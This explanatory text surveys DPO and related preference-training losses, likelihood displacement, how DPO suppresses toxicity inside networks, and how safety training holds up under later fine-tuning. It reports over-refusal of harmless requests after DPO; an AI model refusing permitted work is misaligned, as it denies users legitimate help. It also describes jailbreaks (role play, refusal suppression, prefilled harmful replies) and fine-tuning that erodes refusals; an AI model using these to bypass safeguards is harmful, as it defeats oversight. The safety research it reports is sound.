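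The loss permits the displaced outcome but does not alone cause it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, a DPO step would raise the valid answer's score, lower the invalid one's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. At a margin of $\ln 25$, the probabilities would be 0.83 for the valid answer, 0.06 for the invalid one and 0.11 for the third outcome, close to the cured model. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so a step that separates two responses also changes the scores of many others.

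### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the preference loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used statements that a model answers with a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". They first fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to as little as 0.27, but the tokens that gained were variants such as "yes" with a leading space. When it learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85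 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Long responses and conflicts between training examples can't explain these results, because each run used one prompt and one-token answers.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A model computes each token's score by multiplying a vector for the token with a hidden vector for the context. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training shifts the hidden vector by the difference between them, which is $-1 - (-2) = +1$. This changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the odds of "Yes" against "No" increase more than sevenfold. Real vectors have thousands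 of dimensions, and Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Other tokens gain most when their vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, and this difference may have little to do with what the chosen token means.

They also trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred response when both had the same label. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell similarly on new requests. Both models already refused most requests before training, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs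 lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and probability shifted to responses that complied with the request.

An operator could easily repeat this mistake. If Nike's chatbot rarely mentions Adidas, two sampled replies will usually both obey a ban on mentioning it, and the operator will reject one based on a general quality score. Such pairs contain no information about the ban, and the refusal experiment suggests that training on them can do harm.

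To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the chosen responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups. In the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict displacement, nor did the similarity of the final hidden vectors alone. The raw score also increases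 when the rejected response is longer, so for the refusal data they used a version adjusted for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

Researchers still disagree about what to do with similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to these pairs but measure similarity in different ways. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, partly because identifying them takes extra computation. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and orders training by difficulty. In tests on Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had higher win rates than two fixes that change the loss. However, the tests measured general chat quality, where displacement may do less harm than in refusal training.

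Displacement can also be concentrated in a few tokens. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the response's log-probability drops by 6.2, as much as if the log-probabilities of 62 tokens each dropped by 0.1. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the displacement it measured to such outliers. The term it adds, which targets low-probability tokens, kept the likelihood of the chosen responses roughly steady during DPO.

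### Why the rejected response dominates the loss

In the worked example, the valid answer's probability starts at 0.30 and can't exceed 1, so raising it can add at most $\ln(1/0.30) \approx 1.20$ to the margin. Lowering the invalid answer's probability can add any amount, because its logarithm has no lower limit. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.005 adds as much as reducing it from 0.50 to 0.25. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss can approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, even if the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as its probability doesn't also reach zero. Long replies start with tiny probabilities, so they have more room to rise, but no single wording should become nearly certain.

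Cho and colleagues also argue that the loss becomes unstable because its derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This overstates the problem, because the network adjusts scores rather than probabilities, and the derivative with respect to those scores stays bounded. However, the loss keeps pushing the rejected response's probability down after this has stopped being useful. In the displaced model, the invalid answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, but the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ is 0.42, which is 84% of its initial value.

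When a small Qwen model was trained with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled preference pairs, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability, but the rejected ones lost it faster. Lambert reports a run of Olmo 1B in which the margin between chosen and rejected responses also widened while the chosen responses' log-probability drifted down. Operators should therefore log the two log-probabilities separately during training. They also need to sample replies, because the margin can grow without changing what the model writes, as happened with a small Portuguese model trained against a fixed kind of output.

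### Limiting the rejected term

Cho and colleagues' own repair, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability under the trained model with a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture for the example can't fall below 0.25, even if the trained model never gives the invalid answer. Any further improvement has to come from the valid answer. The researchers proved that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. The valid answer can therefore still lose half its probability. The proof also covers only a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while some chosen responses lose more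 than that.

Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions that a program can check. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 30.0% right with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. These results come from one run per configuration, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

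*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It considers penalties based on a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is a response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference model. To resist displacement, $f$ must have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above, though the paper does not prove that this condition is sufficient. The KL divergence behind DPO corresponds to $f(t) = t\ln t$, which fails the condition because its minimum is at $1/e \approx 0.37$. A new loss that meets the condition, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

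### Raising the chosen response directly

The most obvious repair is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\ln\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

This separates the two outcomes, because with $\alpha = 1$ the extra term is 0.11 for the cured model and 1.90 for the displaced one. But $\alpha$ is hard to choose. The push on the chosen response is now $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the preference part starts at 0.05 and then fades, while the SFT part stays at 1, so training becomes mostly imitation. In Cho and colleagues' run on the small dataset, this pushed the probabilities of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference. The method still scored slightly above DPO on IFEval, at 26.0 for the small Qwen model and 73.5 for the larger one. In Razin and colleagues'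 refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its original probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta M - \lambda\beta\max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}\right)\right)$$

A large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, the displaced model's loss rises to 0.706, above the starting value. But if the probability of its invalid answer fell further, to 0.0001, the loss would be 0.499, lower than the cured model's. In Cho and colleagues' tests on IFEval, DPO-Positive scored 1.2 points higher than DPO with the small Qwen model and 0.3 points lower with the larger one.

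Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, introduced, combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage and needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ln P(y_w) - \lambda\ln\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so longer replies are not at a disadvantage. The SFT term accounts for most of the loss, since $\lambda$ is usually small (0.1 for Mistral-7B). On AlpacaEval, where a strong model judges whether a reply beats a baseline reply, Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons when trained with ORPO and 50.6% when trained with SFT followed by DPO. This comparison may overstate ORPO's advantage, because the researchers could not evaluate the outputs of their own SFT-and-DPO version of Llama-2 7B, which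 suggests that their DPO settings were poor.

### Dropping the reference model

The rejected response can still be more likely than the chosen one when the margin is positive. Suppose the reference model assigns a valid answer a probability of 0.01 and an invalid one 0.50. If DPO doubles the valid answer's probability and halves the invalid one's, the margin is $\ln 4$, but the invalid answer is still 12.5 times as likely. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that in almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin after DPO, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token.

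Their method, simple preference optimization (SimPO), compares these averages directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. When the loss did not divide by length, Mistral-7B produced long, repetitive text, and its win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. A badly designed preference loss can therefore create the repetition loops that someone may be trying to suppress.

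Meng and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias toward longer replies. In the table, "Base" means a base model they first fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" means an existing chat model.

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
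| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

ORPO does worse than DPO in all four columns here, so its large advantage in Hong and colleagues' own tests was probably due in large part to the weak baseline. ORPO did better on mathematics, where Mistral-7B Base scored 28.1% on GSM8K before preference tuning, 21.8% after DPO, 22.2% after SimPO and 42.2% after ORPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term preserved the model's mathematical ability, although the Instruct version lost a few points under ORPO too. They also found that raising SimPO's target $\gamma$ lowers the likelihood of chosen responses, and that setting it too high makes replies worse.

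### Penalising the model's default answer

DPO leaves out the answer that the reference model would give by default, unless it happens to be in the pair. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds this answer, $y_g$, which the reference model produces by always picking the most likely token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g), \qquad w = \max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}\right)$$

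$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g) = -\frac{2}{\beta_p}\ln\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta_p}{|y_g|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_g|x) - \gamma_p\right)$$

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ falls as the default answer becomes less likely, and $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ control its shape. The weight $w$ switches the penalty off once the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2, with the same length correction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 46.4% with the penalty, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. Gemma-2-9B-IT scored 78.2% with the penalty, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 73.1% for SimPO. Sun chose the penalty's settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

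For suppression, penalizing the default answer makes sense if that answer is the violation, as in the worked example, where the invalid answer is the most likely one. But if Nike's chatbot would by default recommend a suitable Nike shoe, the penalty could make a good reply less likely. Sun does not say how to tell which default answers deserve a penalty.

The next table applies each loss to the worked example, treating every answer as one token. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and its extensions, $\lambda = 0.5$ for Bounded-DPO, $\alpha = 1$ for the added SFT term, $\lambda = 5$ for DPO-Positive and $\lambda = 0.1$ for ORPO. SimPO has $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, and Sun's three penalty settings are all 1. Only values in the same row are comparable.

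| Loss | Reference | Cured | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.613 | 0.694 |
| DPO with SFT term | 1.897 | 0.650 | 2.442 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.545 | 0.706 |
| ORPO | 1.324 | 0.106 | 1.903 |
| SimPO | 2.146 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| DPO with Sun's penalty | 1.570 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

SimPO and Sun's method do best on the chat benchmark, even though their losses are the same for the cured and displaced models. Chat questions have many good answers, so probability that leaves the chosen response will often go to another good one. Razin and colleagues likewise suspect that displacement is often harmless in general chat training. It should be more dangerous where few answers are valid, such as in a calculation or a call to a tool with an exact name. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model produces a specific unwanted output, so they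 can't show which loss suppresses one best. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

### Imitation without counter-examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the chosen responses avoids displacement because it raises their probability directly, but it may also raise the probability of the rejected responses. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M this way on a set of dialogues, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

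This is possible because any single reply has a tiny probability, so two replies can both become more likely while many others become less likely. A reply about Nike and one that adds a sentence about Adidas share most of their wording and the same shoe-shop style. SFT lowers the probability of "Adidas" at the points where a training reply continues with another word, but the name can come up in many other places.

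### Penalties without a comparison

Unlikelihood training pushes against unwanted tokens without comparing two responses. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop models from repeating themselves. At each position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\ln p(x_t|x_{<t}) - \alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\ln\big(1 - p(c|x_{<t})\big)$$

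where $x_t$ is the correct next token, $x_{<t}$ the text before it and $C_t$ a set of tokens to discourage. For repetition, $C_t$ contains the tokens already used, apart from the correct one. In a second version, the model writes a continuation, and training penalises the tokens in any phrase that it repeats.

The penalty's push on a token's score is proportional to the token's probability, so it almost disappears when the token becomes rare. At a probability of 0.01, it is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.50, whereas the push in DPO depends on the margin and may have barely weakened. The formula also shows where the freed probability goes. If a discouraged token has probability $p_{\text{neg}}$, the score of any other incorrect token $i$ changes in proportion to

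$$-p_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, such tokens lose score when $p_{\text{neg}}$ is below 0.5 and gain score when it is above. Training against a highly probable unwanted token therefore moves some of its probability to other wrong tokens, though the likelihood term always raises the correct token's score.

Welleck and colleagues measured the share of four-word sequences that repeated earlier ones in the same continuation. For a model trained on Wikipedia text, combining both versions of the method cut that share from 44% to 6% when the software always chose the most likely token. With beam search, which keeps several candidates as it searches for the most probable continuation, the share fell from 52% to 1.3%, close to the 0.6% in human text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with the second version reduced repetition from 51% to 4% in a comparable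 test, with little effect on its ability to predict text.

An unlikelihood penalty is well suited to reducing repetition because a program can identify the repeated tokens. It is less suited to whole replies, since most tokens in a bad reply are harmless. When Sun applied the penalty to the default answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.4%, slightly below plain DPO. Other researchers avoid penalizing the harmless tokens by applying a preference loss only to the token where the unwanted output begins.

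Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine imitation with a penalty on whole harmful replies. Their method, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\ln\pi_\theta(y_s\,|\,x\oplus y_{h,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma\!\left(-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)}\right)$$

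where $y_s$ is a refusal, $y_h$ a harmful reply and $x\oplus y_{h,<k}$ the request followed by the first few tokens of the harmful reply. The first term therefore teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to comply. Its push does not fade as the harmful reply becomes less likely, whereas in DPO the push towards the refusal weakens with the margin. The second term lowers the harmful reply's probability relative to the reference model, and its push does fade.

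Zhao and colleagues tested DOOR on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report that it substantially reduced successful attacks, especially those in which the attacker writes the start of the harmful reply. Constantly pushing a model towards refusal could also make it refuse harmless requests, so they mixed ordinary instructions into the training and tested separately for over-refusal. The approach fits refusals well because one short refusal works for many requests. But Nike's chatbot needs a different valid reply for almost every customer, and training it to imitate a limited set of replies too strongly could make its answers less varied.

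## What preference training changes inside the network

Preference tuning can make an unwanted output rare either by removing the part of the network that produces it or by leaving that part in place and changing the computation so that it usually bypasses it. The difference matters if someone later retrains the model for another purpose, because an ability that is still in the weights can come back. The evidence so far mostly supports bypassing, and most of it concerns toxic text and harmful requests.

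### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

An early study looked at GPT-2 medium, an open model from 2019 with 24 layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, wanted to know how DPO stops it from writing insults and obscenities. They concentrated on the feed-forward networks, whose output in each layer is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

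The value vector $v_i$ is a fixed set of weights that makes some tokens more likely and others less. The activation $m_i$ depends on the text so far and sets how strongly neuron $i$ adds its vector to the residual stream.

To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It was right 94% of the time. The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so they could search for the value vectors that point in the most similar direction. Many of the top 128 favour swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

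They then built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen response was GPT-2's most likely continuation of the sentence, and the rejected response was the continuation it produced while a technique called PPLM pushed its activations in the direction the probe identified as toxic. DPO on these pairs cut the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

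DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction), and the toxic value vectors were still there, but their activations dropped. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which made the toxic neurons activate less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they restored the behaviour.

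One weakness of the study is that it used the same probe to find the toxic neurons and to guide the writing of the rejected responses. An analysis built around a single direction can easily miss changes elsewhere in the network.

### Why a few toxic neurons explain so little

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024) trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the same pairs. They tested the toxic-neuron explanation with activation patching, the method Rana used on bans. In the model before DPO, they set the activations of selected neurons to the average values those neurons have after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity only by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

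| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Untrained, 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Untrained, four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. To explain the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the toxic direction had changed. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had moved away from toxicity, and the others towards it. These opposing changes partly cancel out, and the drop in toxicity is their net effect.

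They sorted the neurons that had moved away from toxicity into four groups. The table gives each group's share of these neurons, in percent.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Down | 6.9 | 25.4 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Down | 39.1 | 24.4 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
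| Away from toxicity | Positive | Up | 3.2 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Up | 50.9 | 25.5 | 28.6 | 29.8 |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the first row. In the second row, the toxic value vectors have negative activations, so they already subtract toxicity, and lowering the activations subtracts more. Patching all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and almost as much in the other two. Patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose activations DPO shifted in the direction that increases toxicity.

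That success partly follows from how the four groups are defined, since together they contain every neuron that moved in the right direction. The shares are also less informative than they look. In the three larger models, about half of all activations are negative, so chance would produce four groups of roughly equal size. In GPT-2 medium, 87% of activations are negative, and the two groups with negative activations make up 90% of the total. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.005) between how far a neuron's activation shifted and how closely its value vector matched the toxic direction.

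DPO spreads its effect across many neurons, so an operator cannot inspect or delete a few of them to confirm that the unwanted output has gone. Yang and colleagues think the likely cause is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it favours many small changes over a few large ones. They describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked".

They also imitated DPO without training, by shifting the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, up or down according to the neuron's value vector. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and scored lower than DPO in the other three models. But the continuations overlapped less with real Wikipedia text than DPO's did, so their quality was lower.

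### Reusing what the model already has

The earlier example of training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" suggests why DPO might produce a uniform shift. The push on the hidden vector came from the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and that difference is the same for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore approximates DPO on a single concept as adding one fixed vector to the hidden state:

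$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha d$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the original hidden state, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. This is a simplification for longer responses, because a single fixed direction determines the preference only at the first token where the two responses differ.

DPO can also strengthen something the model already does. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied questions where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. Before training, they identified a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that separates answers based on the passage from answers based on memory, and the eight attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) that mattered most. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from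 59% to 96%, counting only answers that clearly followed either the passage or memory. After training, seven of those heads were still among the eight most important, and the direction had barely changed. Adding that direction to the untrained model recovered 35% of DPO's gain, and subtracting it from the trained model suppressed the gain.

Training does not necessarily act on the feature the operator has in mind. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained an adapter that could only turn a model's internal features up or down, then disabled different kinds of feature to see how much the preference loss rose. In a 2-billion-parameter model, disabling a feature related to style and presentation raised the loss nearly 37 times as much, on average, as disabling one related to alignment. If Nike's chosen replies are also tidier than its rejected ones, much of what the model learns may be tidiness.

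*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, in refusal training, both SFT and DPO concentrate their signal on the first few tokens and leave the model close to its original behaviour later in the reply. This suits refusals, because the opening words usually determine whether the model refuses. DOOR addresses the weaker signal later in the reply by training on replies that have already begun to comply. Adidas could first appear in a reply's third sentence, so Nike would probably need preference pairs that share an opening and diverge there.

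### How long suppression lasts

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested how well DPO holds up when the model is later fine-tuned on harmless data. It compared DPO with three forms of representation steering, which changes activations during generation but not the weights. All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response to a request. Two of the steering methods, which add a fixed vector to the activations, made little difference. The third, flow steering, worked better. It uses a small trained network to move activations from unsafe towards safe.

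The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers, without repeating the DPO or updating the steering. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered before and after this step. One attack presents the request as part of a role play. The other, refusal suppression, discourages the model from refusing.

| Model and attack | No safeguard | DPO | Flow steering |
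|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, role play | 83.3 → 84.9 | 1.3 → 41.0 | 65.2 → 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal suppression | 34.9 → 51.9 | 0.3 → 17.0 | 25.6 → 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, role play | 16.6 → 39.3 | 0.0 → 2.9 | 15.3 → 9.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal suppression | 29.7 → 35.8 | 0.0 → 14.7 | 14.4 → 25.9 |

DPO started with a much lower compliance rate than the alternatives, but fine-tuning weakened its protection considerably, especially on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen2.5-14B, its compliance rate under role play rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. DPO still had the lowest rate in every comparison after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the models without a safeguard more compliant, so part of DPO's loss has little to do with DPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B under refusal suppression, DPO's lead over no safeguard was 34.6 points before fine-tuning and 34.9 points after.

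Flow steering's apparent durability on Llama under role play depended on the layer where it was applied. At a different layer, the rate of unwanted outputs rose from 7.7% to 71.2%. Most of the main results come from a single training run, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

DPO's side effects varied by model. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the small Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 47.6% to 69.2% after DPO, which is severe over-suppression, while Llama's fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. Neither model's school mathematics score changed by more than a point.

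The better method also depended on the number of pairs. With 200 of these pairs, the small Qwen model answered 33.5% of requests under refusal suppression after DPO and 27.4% with flow steering. With 1,000 pairs, DPO did better, at 24.0% against 26.3%. The kind of pair mattered even more. DPO on the 5,406 pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one left the rate at 0.3%, compared with 9.9% for DPO on all 63,094 pairs in the original dataset, many of which lack that contrast. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of two refusals can be counterproductive.

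In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models' internals to see why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 ordinary examples could raise the share of harmful requests a model answered from near zero to well over half. It made little difference whether the examples conflicted with the safety training, so filtering the new data would not have prevented the problem. Using the logit lens, they found that the tendency to refuse still built up through the layers after fine-tuning, but the tendency to comply now rose earlier and ended higher. A small number of safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests the model had not lost the underlying information.

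Ordinary instruction data consist of requests that the model fulfils, so training on them works against refusing. Such data rarely mention Adidas, so a ban on the name might last longer, though neither study tested one. It is safest to measure the violation rate again after any further training and to repeat the preference tuning if the rate has risen. Guan and colleagues also used a probe to check finished replies and replaced suspicious ones with a refusal. On the fine-tuned 14B model with DPO, this cut the average rate across both attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

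### Text seen only as a rejected example

A model has to process a rejected response to learn to avoid it, and it may memorise the text. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed this can happen, using artificial passwords and a small open model, Pythia-160M. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so a model that had memorised nothing would give each correct token a probability of 1 in 26.

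The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". DPO then used 2,560 fixed passwords as rejected responses and random ones as chosen responses, so the model could succeed only by memorising the passwords it had to avoid. Finally, the model learned to write 95% of those fixed passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalise all of them after "regular". The remaining 5% appeared only as rejected responses, but after "reverse" the model gave their tokens 13% more probability than chance, on average over eight runs.

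This raises the probability of a correct token from about 3.8% to 4.3%. A whole password becomes roughly seven times as likely as chance, but chance is about 1 in $4\times10^{22}$, so the model would never write one in practice. Roger also measured the effect at its peak during the last phase. The effect depended on the two cue words, on freezing the second half of the network during the second phase, and, in some models, on keeping the held-out share below 25%. Roger later added larger Pythia models, but the passwords were still artificial.

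Few operators would train a model to write most of its rejected responses in another context, as this experiment did, and the name Adidas is not a secret. The result is still a good reason to keep actual secrets, such as a leaked password or the name of an unreleased shoe, out of the rejected responses.

Training a model to avoid a word can also affect its answers on unrelated tasks. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They used DPO to train copies of the model to avoid one word when choosing from a list. The avoided word then had the lowest value on this axis in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. When prompted to use the avoided word in a program's names, these copies wrote longer code with more comments. The original model does the same when researchers push its activations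 towards low value. The shift in value is small, but it suggests that a trained ban can leave the word with a negative association that carries over into other tasks.

### What a prompt changes instead

A system prompt also changes activations, but its effect ends as soon as Nike deletes the sentence about Adidas. In Rana's test, the effect of banning a word showed up mainly in the last few layers. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) reports that prompts written to change a model's persona shifted activations from the early layers onwards, with larger shifts in deeper layers. A steering vector, by contrast, disturbed the computation at the one layer where the researchers added it.

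DPO's offset also builds up across layers, but it is present in every conversation, even when the prompt doesn't state the rule. Neither DPO nor prompting removes the model's knowledge of Adidas. Further fine-tuning can weaken the trained ban, and it may also make the model less likely to follow a ban stated in the prompt. If Nike keeps the trained ban in a separate low-rank adapter, it can undo the training completely by removing the adapter, just as it can remove the prompted ban by deleting the sentence.

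## Rejected responses sampled from a model

Operators who train a model on preference pairs usually get the invalid replies from the model itself. They sample several replies to each prompt, check them, and pair a valid reply with an invalid one. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company TeleAI does this. A program checks code with unit tests, mathematics against the right answer, and replies to precise instructions against rules, while a model judge scores open-ended replies from 0 to 10. The chosen response can come from any of several strong models but must score at least 8. The rejected response must score at least two points lower and come from TeleAI's own models, so that they learn from their own errors.

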